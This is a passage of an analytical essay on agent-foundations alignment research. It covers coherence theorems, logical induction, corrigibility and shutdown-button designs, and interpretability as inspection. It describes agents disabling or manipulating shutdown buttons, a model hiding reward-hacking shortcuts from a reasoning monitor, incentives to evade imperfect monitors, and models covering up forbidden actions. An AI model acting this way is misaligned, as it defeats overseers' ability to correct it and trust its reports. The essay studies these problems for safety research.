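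They cite evidence that trained networks often share concepts with people and with each other, but they treat their theorem as only a first foothold. At the end of 2025 they listed what they still didn't have:

- They could sometimes identify which variables belong in a high-level description, but not the laws that connect them. For a gas, this would be like finding pressure, volume and temperature without finding the gas law.
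- They knew what information has to pass between parts of a system, but not which way of representing it is natural. In particular, they couldn't explain why so many technical descriptions take the form of diagrams with boxes and connecting lines.
- Given a high-level summary, they had no efficient way to produce a realistic sample of the low-level details.
- They understood least about how a trained network comes to represent the structure of its environment. They called this area wide open and had moved their main effort to finding the next foothold.

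Another commenter warned that singular learning theory, one of their tools for the last problem, describes an ideal learner that compares every possible setting of a network's parameters. Gradient descent uses only information about settings near the current one, so it may never find a solution that the ideal learner would rank higher.

### Goals, beliefs and the missing step

The three results constrain different parts of an agent:

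| Result | What it constrains | What it leaves open | Assumption most in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence theorems | How an agent's goals fit together | What the goals are | Complete preferences |
| World-model theorems | What a capable agent has learned | Which goal it pursues by itself | Success on a wide range of long goals |
| Natural latents | Which concepts translate between agents | Whether an agent cares about them | Agreement in predictions |

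Of the candidate laws, only coherence theorems constrain goals, and they apply regardless of what the goals are about. An agent that wants as many diamonds as possible and one that wants to destroy every diamond can both have perfectly coherent preferences. Coherence therefore doesn't distinguish good goals from bad ones, or give any reason to expect a system's goals to improve as it becomes more coherent.

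World-model theorems constrain an agent's beliefs. Richens and colleagues compare their result with two related problems. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the goal from a policy and a world model. Richens and colleagues' method infers the world model from a policy and a goal. In the door example, the observer has to give the robot a goal before learning anything from its choices, so the theorem assumes an agent that already accepts goals from outside. A system that only pretends to accept them might satisfy this condition during testing but not later.

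Natural latents also constrain an agent's beliefs, specifically the concepts those beliefs use. They come closest to helping a designer choose an AI's goal, because they could let the designer find the AI's own concept of a diamond. But an agent can have an accurate concept of something without wanting it. Wentworth and Lorell would still have to connect the concept to whatever directs the AI's search. None of these theorems guarantees that a trained network has a separate search process with a replaceable target.

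This gap comes from the same generality that makes the theorems attractive. They apply to a superintelligence because they hold regardless of whether the agent came from engineers, evolution or gradient descent. To give an agent a chosen goal, people would also need to know how the way they build it affects the goal it ends up with, and the theorems don't cover that.

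## Whether such laws exist and what the search has produced

Coherence theorems, world-model theorems and natural latents are separate results with different assumptions. Agent-foundations researchers hope they are early pieces of one compact theory. Whether such a theory exists depends on whether intelligence has short general laws, which people in AI safety have debated for years.

### A simple core, and the example of computation

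Yudkowsky expects such laws to exist, and argues in *AGI Ruin* that a relatively simple structure explains why complicated thinking machines work. One of his reasons is that people have walked on the Moon, although natural selection never rewarded rocketry. If human brains were only a set of unrelated tricks for finding food and avoiding predators, they should have been useless for it. This is good evidence that human intelligence is general, but weaker evidence that a simple structure explains it, because a large, untidy collection of abilities might also cover new problems once people combine them.

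In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) takes the theory of computation as a model. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Other mathematicians proposed quite different definitions of a step-by-step procedure, and all of them turned out to cover the same problems. Turing could therefore prove things about every such procedure at once. Suppose someone had a program H that could tell whether any given program will ever stop. A programmer could then write a program P that runs H on P, loops forever if H's output is "stops", and stops if the output is "runs forever". H would be wrong about P, so H can't exist. The result holds for every computer built since, whatever its parts.

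Altair thinks that people in Charles Babbage's time could have worked out this theory without knowing about transistors, if they had badly needed it. Archimedes could not have, because he had never come across the idea of a computing machine. Researchers today have lived among agents all their lives, so in Altair's view they already have the facts and need to understand them.

Two readers doubted Altair's claim that Turing was trying to help people build better computers. One recalled from a biography that Turing was answering David Hilbert's question in pure mathematics about whether a procedure could settle every logical statement. Altair wasn't confident either way. If the readers are right, Turing had an advantage that agent-foundations researchers lack, because Hilbert had given him a precise yes-or-no question.

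An anonymous critic argues that computation may be unusual in having a neat formalization. People remember the mathematics that later proved useful and forget the far larger amount that never did, so such successes look more common than they are. The critic quotes the AI safety researcher Conor Leahy, who contrasts computation, where people found a deep and correct way to think, with consciousness, where it isn't clear that the word refers to anything coherent. Reasoning from Turing's success assumes that agency is like computation in this respect. Another commenter answered that most experiments also produce nothing useful, and that a few theoretical ideas, such as Einstein's analysis of simultaneity, account for a large share of scientific progress. The low success rate is a good reason to expect any particular formalism to fail, but it doesn't show that the search is a waste of time.

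Mateusz Bagiński suggested the study of complex systems as a less tidy comparison. By Kleiber's law, for example, an animal's energy use grows roughly as the three-quarter power of its mass, so an animal 10,000 times as heavy as another needs only about 1,000 times as much energy. Biologists found this pattern by measuring animals, and Geoffrey West and colleagues later derived it from the networks that carry supplies around the body. If agency is like this, it has laws, but researchers may have to notice them in real systems before they can derive them.

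There is a little evidence that idealized theories describe real AI. AIXI's rule of giving more weight to simpler programs yields an ideal method for predicting any computable sequence. Cole Wyeth predicted that language models would approximate this method reasonably well without special training. Wyeth reported in a comment on Altair's post that they apparently do, but calls the connection very loose.

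### Momentum or fitness

Richard Ngo, who was sceptical of the view that such laws exist, gave it its usual name, "realism about rationality", in September 2018, according to *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the debate. A realist thinks that intelligence is like momentum, which is mass times velocity for planets and cannonballs alike. Ngo suspected that it is more like evolutionary fitness. Biologists need the concept of fitness but have no short formula for it, because an organism's fitness depends on nearly everything about the organism and its surroundings. For example, a white coat helps a bear on the ice but would be a handicap in a forest.

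Ngo later restated the worry in terms of limits. He argued that one mind can be more intelligent than another without there being a perfect rationality that both approach, just as one organism can be fitter than another even though perfect fitness makes no sense. If he is right, a theory that starts from ideal agents rests on an incoherent concept. The objection challenges the hope for laws that hold in the superintelligent limit, although a law could apply to a superintelligence that wasn't perfect.

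Abram Demski accepted much of the comparison and drew the opposite conclusion. Demski thinks that rationality probably is closer to fitness, and points out that biologists still wanted a theory of evolution and got one. The theory of kin selection shows how this can work. Natural selection favours helping a relative when

$$rb>c,$$

where $c$ is the number of offspring the helper gives up, $b$ is the number the relative gains, and $r$ measures how closely related they are. Giving up one offspring so that a full sibling can have three more passes the test, because $\tfrac12\times 3=1.5$. Doing the same for a first cousin fails, because $\tfrac18\times 3\approx 0.4$. Biologists can use this rule without a formula for fitness, though they have to measure $b$ and $c$ in each case.

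Rohin Shah replied that he doubts an imprecise theory can help with systems several steps away from it. Engineers can build a search engine on logic gates because every layer in between works almost perfectly. If each layer were right only 90% of the time, five layers would all be right 59% of the time.

Another exchange concerned matrix multiplication, which combines two $n\times n$ tables of numbers. The school method takes about $n^3$ steps. Later methods took about $n^{2.8}$ and then $n^{2.4}$, but each was more complicated than the last. A commenter concluded that algorithms don't get simpler as they get better, and that the same may be true of intelligence. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, answered that mathematicians should still be able to prove either what the best exponent is or that the methods can keep improving without end. However, intelligence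 lacks the precise definition that matrix multiplication had from the start.

In a comment on Altair's post, Ngo wrote that he now holds something very close to the view he had criticized, and that people should treat even sociology and ethics more like physics.

### A mind with no separate goal

Even if ideal agents obey laws, the first powerful AI systems may be far from ideal. Soares expects them to be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess", with no distinct goal that the rest of the mind serves. He explains in *What I mean by "alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all"* that such a mind's eventual behaviour would depend on how it reflects on itself and resolves the tensions among its parts. He also believes that a full superintelligence will have finished this process and will act as if it pursued one goal, which by then it won't let anyone change.

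A reply to his post describes an AI that wants to make water and discovers that there are two kinds, ordinary water and heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms carry an extra neutron. Different parts of the AI may favour different kinds, so that it keeps undoing its own work. Or it may conclude that it only wanted heavy water, or decide to put 90% of its resources into heavy water and 10% into ordinary water. Coherence arguments count against the first outcome because it is wasteful, but they allow the other two and any other fixed split.

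If Soares is right, laws of ideal agents would describe a system best once it is finished, when people could no longer change it. To help people intervene earlier, a theory would have to explain how competing parts become a coherent agent and what determines which parts win. The existing theorems don't cover this. Altair's anonymous critic adds that if people and today's AI systems are too messy for the theory, the first dangerous system may be too. Altair wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, but doesn't have one yet.

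Soares argues in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* that the reasoning people would need to untangle an AI and aim it would also make it more capable, because a tangled mind makes mistakes and sometimes defeats its own purposes. He guesses that the first big gains in capability would come before the first big gains in alignment, so a good theory of agency could increase the danger before reducing it.

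### Laws of capability without laws of alignment

Yudkowsky thinks capability has a simple core but alignment does not. Different learners in the same world have the same facts to discover, but there are endlessly many consistent goals they could have. He also thinks that accepting correction goes against the way capable agents reason, and he cites MIRI's failure to find a formula for an agent that lets people shut it down.

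On this view, laws of agency would mostly help people understand the difficulties they face. They wouldn't supply the missing connection between how designers build a system and the goal it ends up with, and Yudkowsky gives no reason to expect a law that does.

He nevertheless believes that simple solutions exist. He writes that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares current methods to the sigmoid function, $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, which engineers used in neural networks for decades. Its slope is never more than $1/4$. During training, a correction that passes back through ten layers is multiplied by ten such slopes, which, leaving aside the network's weights, shrinks it by a factor of more than a million, since $4^{10}=1{,}048{,}576$. Engineers later switched to the function $\max(x,0)$,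 whose slope is 1 for every positive input, so it doesn't shrink the correction.

Yudkowsky's two beliefs are compatible, because training may not tend to produce aligned systems by itself even if people can find a simple method that may do so. The hope for agent foundations then rests on finding good design methods, using laws of capability to work out what those methods must withstand. But engineers learned how well $\max(x,0)$ works largely by training networks with it, so his example is better evidence that simple solutions exist than that researchers should look for them through theory.

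### Logical induction

Logical induction is the clearest case of agent-foundations researchers answering one of their own questions. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) addresses how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical claims before it has had time to check them. The paper describes an imaginary market with a share for every claim. A share pays one dollar if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 30%. Meanwhile, a separate program slowly proves theorems.

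Suppose a share in some claim costs 30 cents and a share in its denial costs 50 cents. A trader can buy one of each for 80 cents and be sure of a dollar, without knowing what the claim is about. If the market keeps offering such bargains, the trader's profits have no limit.

Let $V_n(W)$ be the value of a trader's holdings on day $n$ if the world is $W$, where $W$ is any assignment of true and false to the claims that fits what the program has proved so far. The trader exploits the market if, for some fixed $c$,

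$$V_n(W)\ge -c\quad\text{for all } n \text{ and } W,$$

while $V_n(W)$ has no upper limit. In other words, the trader risks a limited amount and can gain an unlimited amount. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. "Efficient" means that a computer can work out the trader's strategy for day $n$ in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that if prices keep failing to reflect a pattern that an efficient method can find, a trader can use that method to exploit the market. The prices in a logical inductor must therefore come to reflect every such pattern. For example, if no efficient method can predict the distant digits of π, the price of "the $n$th digit is a 7" must approach 10 cents. Each price must also approach a limit over time. If one kept moving below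 40 cents and back above 60, a trader who never held more than one share could make at least 20 cents on every swing.

Garrabrant and colleagues also showed how to build such a market. They number the efficient traders 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give trader $k$ a budget of $b$ dollars, for every whole number $b$. They then combine all these traders into one firm, in which trader $k$ with budget $b$ has weight $2^{-k-b}$. No trader can lose more than its budget, so the firm's total losses are at most

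$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\sum_{b=1}^{\infty}2^{-k-b}\,b=2\text{ dollars}.$$

If any one trader could make unlimited profits, the firm's share of them would eventually exceed these losses, and the firm would make unlimited profits too. But each day the market sets prices at which the firm can gain only a tiny amount, and these amounts add up to a limited total. The firm therefore can't exploit the market, so none of the traders can either.

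Prices like these exist only if traders change their orders gradually as the price moves. Consider the claim "the price of this claim today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the claim is true and everyone should buy; otherwise it is false and everyone should sell. No price balances the market if traders can switch abruptly from buying to selling, but a price close to 50 cents does if they must switch gradually. The same restriction lets a logical inductor hold accurate beliefs about its own beliefs without paradox.

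Ordinary probability theory requires a reasoner to know every consequence of its beliefs, and logical induction replaces that requirement with a market condition that a computer can meet. Philosophers and mathematicians had proposed many marks of good reasoning about logic, such as that claims given a 30% probability should turn out true about 30% of the time, and many of these follow from the market condition alone. The condition also has the quality Wentworth wants in a robust definition, since it covers every efficient trader without anyone having to foresee their strategies. Demski uses it to answer Ngo's worry about perfect rationality, because it describes how a limited reasoner improves and doesn't require an ideal one.

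### Why the guarantees have no date

A logical inductor may make any finite number of mistakes. Its prices for the first million days could be random numbers and it would still meet the definition, because traders could make only a limited profit in that time. The guarantees are therefore asymptotic. They describe where prices end up and give no assurance about any particular day.

More work on the algorithm can't fully repair this. Suppose there were a program that took any claim and any margin of error and gave a day by which the price of the claim, if it is provable, would be within that margin of one dollar for good. We could then decide whether any claim is provable by running two searches side by side:

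- The first looks for a proof of the claim.
- The second looks for a day after the program's deadline when the price is still too low.

If the claim is provable, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, the price settles below a dollar, as Garrabrant and colleagues prove, so the second search succeeds for a small enough margin. But by an argument like Turing's, no program can decide provability for every claim in a reasonably rich mathematical theory, so no general timetable exists. By contrast, the world-model theorem quantifies the error for each length of goal.

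Garrabrant and colleagues call their logical induction algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They compare it with the ideal prediction method behind AIXI, which no computer can run but which has the same basic structure as useful methods that combine many predictors' advice. They hope logical induction will inspire practical algorithms in the same way.

Logical induction also leaves some of MIRI's original questions open. Nobody can direct a logical inductor to concentrate on one claim, such as Goldbach's conjecture, and it gives no guaranteed answers about what would follow if a false statement were true. In 1993 a mathematician could sensibly say what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. Now that Andrew Wiles has proved the theorem, its negation can be proved to imply any statement. An agent in the five-and-ten problem faces the same difficulty when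 it considers what would happen if it took the bill it isn't going to take.

### Outside reviews and MIRI's own verdict

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, reviewed five of MIRI's recent results. Its four technical advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, and it also commissioned reviews from seven professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, who managed its AI grants, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

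The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. It tentatively thought the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might fund. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

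Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, having considered $1.5 million a year for two years. The review was a limited test of logical induction because MIRI had not yet written it up, so only Dewey and Christiano assessed it. The next year Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017). Dewey remained sceptical in a personal assessment in 2017, objecting that AIXI had been of no apparent use for real systems.

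MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed, whether or not it had made substantial progress. In *MIRI update and fundraising case*, it attributed part of the disagreement to its pessimism about aligning advanced AI without new methods that have a better theoretical basis than machine learning. The reviewers' warning about deep learning now looks well founded as a forecast, since deep learning produced today's most capable systems, but it doesn't settle whether people can align such systems without that better theory.

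In 2020 Soares, one of MIRI's leaders, wrote that the institute's newer, unpublished work had largely failed. In 2022 his colleague Rob Bensinger reported that Soares and Yudkowsky felt their past alignment research had failed and knew of no new direction promising enough to work on themselves. Bensinger added that they thought the research was producing results, but too slowly to matter before someone built dangerous AI, and that they wanted hundreds of people to try hundreds of other approaches.

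This reading is plausible. The institute was spending about $2 million a year at the time of the review, and few people elsewhere were working on the same questions. Altair wants as many researchers working on agency as there were nuclear physicists. We would expect such a small group to make slow progress whether the laws are hard to find or don't exist, so the slow progress is little evidence about whether they exist. It is a stronger reason to doubt any plan that needs the theory soon.

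### When proofs become cheap

AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so a small group could make much faster progress on any question it can state precisely. But Wentworth and Lorell argue that the hard part of their own work is choosing the right definitions. A proof checker will accept a correct theorem even if the definition it relies on is useless. For example, a program could prove any number of theorems about correlation, and Wentworth's engineer would still be using the wrong measure of what the radio signal gives away. AI systems do make it easier to reject bad definitions, because a researcher can quickly find out whether a proposed definition of an agent or a goal has the properties it should, but someone still has to propose the definition and decide what those properties are.

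## Understanding for design and understanding for inspection

After someone defines a good property, engineers still have to build a system that has it. Agent-foundations researchers want knowledge that helps engineers do this, and they doubt that examining trained networks will provide enough of it.

### Four abilities

In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight over the Mediterranean. Investigators put another Comet's cabin in a tank and pumped water in and out to imitate the pressure changes of many flights, until the wall split. An inspector who finds such a crack has detected a problem, but the investigators could also explain it. Every flight strained the metal a little, most of all around openings in the wall, and cracks grew from there. An engineer who knows this can predict, before a cabin is built, roughly how many flights it will survive, and can design one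 that lasts longer.

The same four abilities come up in arguments about AI, though nobody in the debate uses exactly this list. Let $Q$ be a property such as never deceiving the operators, let $x$ be a finished system, and let $T$ be a method of training such a system.

- Detecting: given $x$, find out whether $Q(x)$ is true.
- Explaining: identify what inside $x$ makes $Q(x)$ true or false.
- Predicting: given $T$, estimate $P(Q(x)\mid T)$ before running $T$.
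- Building: given $Q$, find a $T$ for which $P(Q(x)\mid T)\ge 1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an acceptable risk.

People can have one of these without the others. Doctors recognized diabetes by the sweetness of patients' urine long before they could treat it, and farmers bred faster horses without knowing any genetics.

Interpretability researchers originally aimed at the first three. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes an early statement by Elhage and colleagues, who hoped to explain current safety problems, identify new ones and perhaps anticipate problems in future models.

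Prediction has only recently become a subject of its own. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. For example, suppose 10% of a model's attempts at a task involve cheating, and each round of training doubles the weight of those attempts relative to the rest. Cheating then makes up 18% of attempts after one round and 78% after five. Someone who measured this advantage early could predict the increase, provided the advantage stayed the same.

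A perfect predictor of training results would also let people design AI systems, because they could compare training methods without running them and choose a good one. With an imperfect predictor, this search would favour methods whose results the predictor overestimates, as Goodhart's law suggests.

### When detection can replace design

Training scores what a system does, so it can encourage good behaviour. But in point 17 of *AGI Ruin*, on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky complains that nobody has a general method for putting a particular aim inside the system, or for checking that the aim is there.

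In point 26, Yudkowsky supposes that people look inside a medium-strength system and find that it is planning to kill them. He argues that knowing this wouldn't let them build a stronger system that has no such plan. They could refuse to run the medium-strength system, but another developer might build something similar two years later.

There is a way to get from detection to building, however, which is to keep training new systems until one passes inspection. Let $q$ be the share of training runs that produce a safe system. Suppose the detector passes every safe system and wrongly passes a fraction $m$ of the unsafe ones. The chance that a system which passes really is safe is then

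$$\frac{q}{q+(1-q)m}.$$

With a detector that catches 99% of unsafe systems ($m=0.01$), the results depend heavily on $q$:

| Share of runs that produce a safe system | Average runs until one passes | Chance that it is safe |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 2 | 99% |
| 10% | 9 | 92% |
| 1% | 50 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91 | 9% |

A good detector of unsafe systems is nearly all that people need if training often produces safe ones. If training almost never does, most of the systems that pass will be unsafe ones the detector missed, and they will turn up only after dozens of very expensive training runs. Point 26 is therefore convincing to someone who already shares Yudkowsky's pessimism about training, but much less so to anyone else.

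The calculation also leaves out what developers would learn from the rejected systems. A reliable detector would let them compare training methods to find which ones raise $q$. Engineers often move from inspection to design this way, as the Comet investigators did by testing a spare aircraft in a tank. But developers could do this safely only with systems too weak to defeat them, and would then have to trust that both the detector and the lessons still applied to stronger ones.

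### Corrigibility as a design problem

MIRI's best-known attempt to work in the other direction, from a property to a system, concerns corrigibility. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong listed what they wanted from a corrigible agent. It should tolerate its programmers' attempts to correct it or shut it down, and preferably help. It shouldn't deceive or manipulate them. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and it should preserve the programmers' control when it changes itself or builds other systems.

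They then reduced this to a much smaller problem, an agent with a shutdown button. They wanted a utility function under which the agent

- shuts down if someone presses the button,
- has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing it,
- has no incentive to get it pressed,
- builds only successors and helpers that obey it too, and
- otherwise pursues its normal task.

Suppose the agent makes cups and gets 10 points for a full day's work. There is a 40% chance that the programmers will press the button before the agent starts. The agent could disable the button and lose 1 point, or press the button and lose 0.1. The table shows its expected score for each choice, depending on how many points it gets for shutting down.

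| Points for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Disable it | Press it |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 6.4 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 14 | 9 | 19.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9.9 |

If the reward for shutting down is 1, the agent disables the button, and if it is 20, the agent presses it. Between 7.5 and about 10.2, the agent leaves the button alone. The range is this wide only because tampering carries a penalty. Without one, the agent would have a reason to tamper unless the reward for shutting down exactly equaled the reward for a day's work.

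Armstrong's proposal, utility indifference, sets the reward at this level automatically. Let $U_N$ be the utility function for the normal task and $U_S$ the one for shutting down. After a press, the agent gets $U_S$ plus a compensation that depends on its earlier action $a$:

$$f(a)=E[U_N\mid \text{no press},a]-E[U_S\mid \text{press},a].$$

If shutting down is worth 1 point and carrying on after a press is worth 0, the compensation here is $10-1=9$. The agent gets the 9 points after a press whatever it does next, so it shuts down to collect one more. If $p$ is the chance of a press, its expected score for action $a$ is

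$$(1-p)\,E[U_N\mid\text{no press},a]+p\,\big(E[U_S\mid\text{press},a]+f(a)\big)=E[U_N\mid\text{no press},a].$$

The first $p$ cancels the second, so the agent gains nothing just by making a press more or less likely.

However, under the same formula the agent plans as if nobody will ever press the button, so it has no reason to keep the button working. If the button breaks and repairing it would lower the agent's score by 0.1 points, the agent leaves it broken. If a helper that obeys the button would raise the agent's score to 11 and one that ignores it would raise it to 11.5, the agent builds the second. Building the second helper violates the demand about successors, which would matter a great deal for a system that writes its own software.

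The agent may also have an incentive to get the shutdown button pressed. Suppose the clay is equally likely to be good, which makes the day's work worth 10, or bad, which makes it worth 2. The average is 6. If the agent arranges for someone to press the button whenever the clay is bad, then the clay is always good when nobody presses, so the average without a press is 10. After a press, the compensation brings the score up to 10 as well. The agent therefore scores 10 in both cases, instead of averaging 6.

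A designer can fix this by basing the compensation on what the agent would have earned if that particular press hadn't happened. The agent would then get 2 when the clay is bad, and its average would go back to 6. But this fix gives the agent no reason to build helpers that obey the button.

Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all their requirements. Yudkowsky cites this failure in *AGI Ruin*. He compares making a capable agent corrigible to getting a system that has learned arithmetic to believe that 222 + 222 = 555 as a special case. The system might give that answer in training, but it conflicts with everything else the system knows about addition. The comparison fits an agent that has some other goal and treats the shutdown button as an exception. But a few failed proposals are weak evidence that no solution exists, especially when so few people have looked for one.

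The work does show why designing from theory is attractive, since researchers can find these faults on paper without training a system or risking an accident. The approach is also limited, because even a formula that met every demand would only describe the agent people want. Developers don't write a utility function into a neural network, so they would still need a training method that produces such an agent.

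### Later proposals

Three proposals from 2025 deal with different parts of the problem. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Elliott Thornley develops the idea of an agent with no preference between shorter and longer runs, and proves that, given some further conditions, such an agent ignores how likely each run length is.

Suppose the cup-making agent can make 5 cups in a one-day run and 10 in a two-day run. By giving up one cup, it can raise the chance of the longer run from 60% to 99%. An ordinary maximizer would do so, because its expected output would rise from 8 cups to 8.95. Thornley's agent compares only runs of the same length. Giving up a cup would leave it with 4 cups instead of 5, or 9 instead of 10, so it keeps the cup. For the same reason, it wouldn't give up a cup to repair a broken button.

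Thornley had also worked on the training method earlier, when he and several colleagues trained simple agents in small grid worlds. The reward shrank whenever an agent repeatedly chose the same length of run. The agents learned to vary the length at random and still did their task well. This work comes closer to building a system than the 2015 paper did, but a grid world provides little information about what a superintelligence would learn from the same reward.

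Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* divides the agent's goal into five scores: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having little impact on the world, and doing the task. The weights put the safety scores ahead of the task. Nayebi proves a limit on the chance that the agent breaks a safety rule, even if it has learned each score slightly wrong and plans imperfectly. The guarantee covers agents that create other agents, a case that utility indifference handles badly. But it requires a known limit on the learning errors, which nobody knows how to establish for a very capable system in situations it has never encountered.

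Nayebi also proves that if an adversary can modify an agent in any way, no program can decide in every case whether the modified agent will ever break the rules. As with Turing's halting problem, the proof rules out a universal inspector, but a particular agent may still be easy to check.

Ram Potham and Max Harms want corrigibility to be the system's only goal. This avoids Yudkowsky's arithmetic problem, since the button is no longer an exception to some other purpose. But the approach depends heavily on the system learning the right concept of corrigibility. For example, a system that learned to make people feel in control could keep them happy while ignoring their corrections.

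### Training against a detector

Developers with a detector for bad behaviour will be tempted to use it in training, penalizing the model whenever the detector finds something. In point 27 of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", Yudkowsky warns that such training partly improves the model's thoughts and partly makes the bad ones harder to detect.

Google produced an example by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. A shortcut is a way of scoring well without doing the task, such as writing code that recognizes the test cases. During the run, the model used terms connected with shortcuts 61% less, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

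The technical account is in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). A passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* adds that solutions with the typical features of a shortcut became 26% more common. If shortcuts overall grew at the same rate, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the beginning. The number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to about 46, while the number it did mention fell from 89 to about 80. Someone who counted only the suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

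The penalty probably caused the silence, because the wording stayed about the same in a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring. The penalty may not have caused the growth in shortcuts, since training often rewards them anyway.

This is good evidence that penalizing a visible sign of bad behaviour can remove the sign and leave the behaviour. But it comes from one small run that had no part in any released model, and Google hadn't set out to design a good penalty. The model could also avoid the penalty just by leaving out some words. A detector that reads internal activity might be harder to avoid, or it might fail in the same way after more training. We also can't infer that the model was trying to hide anything, because training can make certain words rarer without any plan to deceive.

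*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) gives a general reason to expect trouble. It considers agents that are rewarded for completing a mission and penalized when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. Suppose breaking the rule raises the expected reward by 3 and the penalty for getting caught is 20. The agent gains by breaking the rule if its chance of getting caught is below $3/20$, or 15%. If the monitor catches a quarter of violations, the agent does better by obeying. If further training makes the agent so good at evasion that the monitor catches only a tenth, the agent does better by breaking the rule, so the extra training has made it less safe.

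Developers could raise the penalty to 100, which lowers the threshold to 3%, but this would also make evasion more valuable. Baum adds that training the agent separately to respect rules may not help if it can tell that training from ordinary work. These arguments concern what the rewards favour. How closely a trained model follows those incentives has to be measured, and Google's run is one of the few measurements.

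The obvious remedy is to use the detector only for checking. Google cited the accident as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. Researchers can then read the reasoning to learn about the model, but they still shouldn't keep changing the training until the reasoning looks good, because that would also optimize against the detector, only more slowly.

### The case for imperfect inspection

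Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agrees that developers don't understand the systems they make. He likens training to growing a plant, because people set the conditions but don't design the parts. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he hopes for something like an MRI scanner for AI. Developers would scan a model for a tendency to deceive or seek power, train it further to correct what they found, and scan it again.

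Amodei doesn't think researchers need a complete theory first, because each improvement to the scanner lets them find more problems. He describes an exercise that he sees as an early sign this can work. One team secretly gave a model a flaw, and several others looked for it. More than one team found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. Evidence from a scanner could also help settle the argument about how dangerous AI is. Amodei complains that people now have mostly abstract reasons to believe or disbelieve in deceptive AI, because nobody can catch a model thinking deceitful thoughts.

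Amodei's plan needs a scanner to detect flaws and relies on ordinary training to fix them. It is a version of training until a system passes, so it works best if $q$ is fairly high or if the scans show developers how to raise it. Repeated scanning also favours flaws that the scanner misses, but a dozen rounds of scanning and retraining select for those flaws far less strongly than millions of training steps that each use the scanner's output.

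Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, expects less from the scanner and wants several imperfect safeguards. Nanda doubts that researchers could prove that a network contains no deception, since they would have to know that they hadn't missed any. But an interpretability tool may catch problems that behavioural tests miss, and a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning may catch others.

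The benefit of combining safeguards depends on whether they miss the same actions. If three safeguards each miss 20% of dangerous actions, independently of one another, $0.2^3$, or 0.8%, get past all three. But if half of each safeguard's misses are actions that all three miss, just over 10% get through. A system that knew about the safeguards and was trying to evade them would look for such actions.

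One defence of this approach compares the safeguards to extra pieces in a chess game. Stockfish, a chess program that no human can beat in a normal game, may lose if it starts without its queen. The usual reply is that Stockfish can't break the rules of chess, whereas a superintelligence could steal the missing piece or change the game. The comparison seems fair for systems that are only somewhat more capable than people. Safeguards that work on such systems could be very valuable, because the systems could help with alignment research. These safeguards don't meet the agent-foundations standard, which concerns far more capable systems, and Nanda doesn't claim that they do.

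Nanda's team and Anthropic's interpretability team have both moved away from trying to explain networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nanda's team now chooses problems that bear directly on making AI go well and measures its progress by experiment. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announces a similar change at Anthropic. The team there had mainly aimed to break networks into understandable components and describe how these work together to produce behaviour. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

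Lindsey explains that Anthropic needs the tools now. Its models and others have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking". Inspectors also have more reason to look at internal activity because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

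Explaining the mechanisms completely has also proved difficult. But methods that translate internal activity into ordinary text, such as the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), have worked better than a sceptic might have expected. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitors, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

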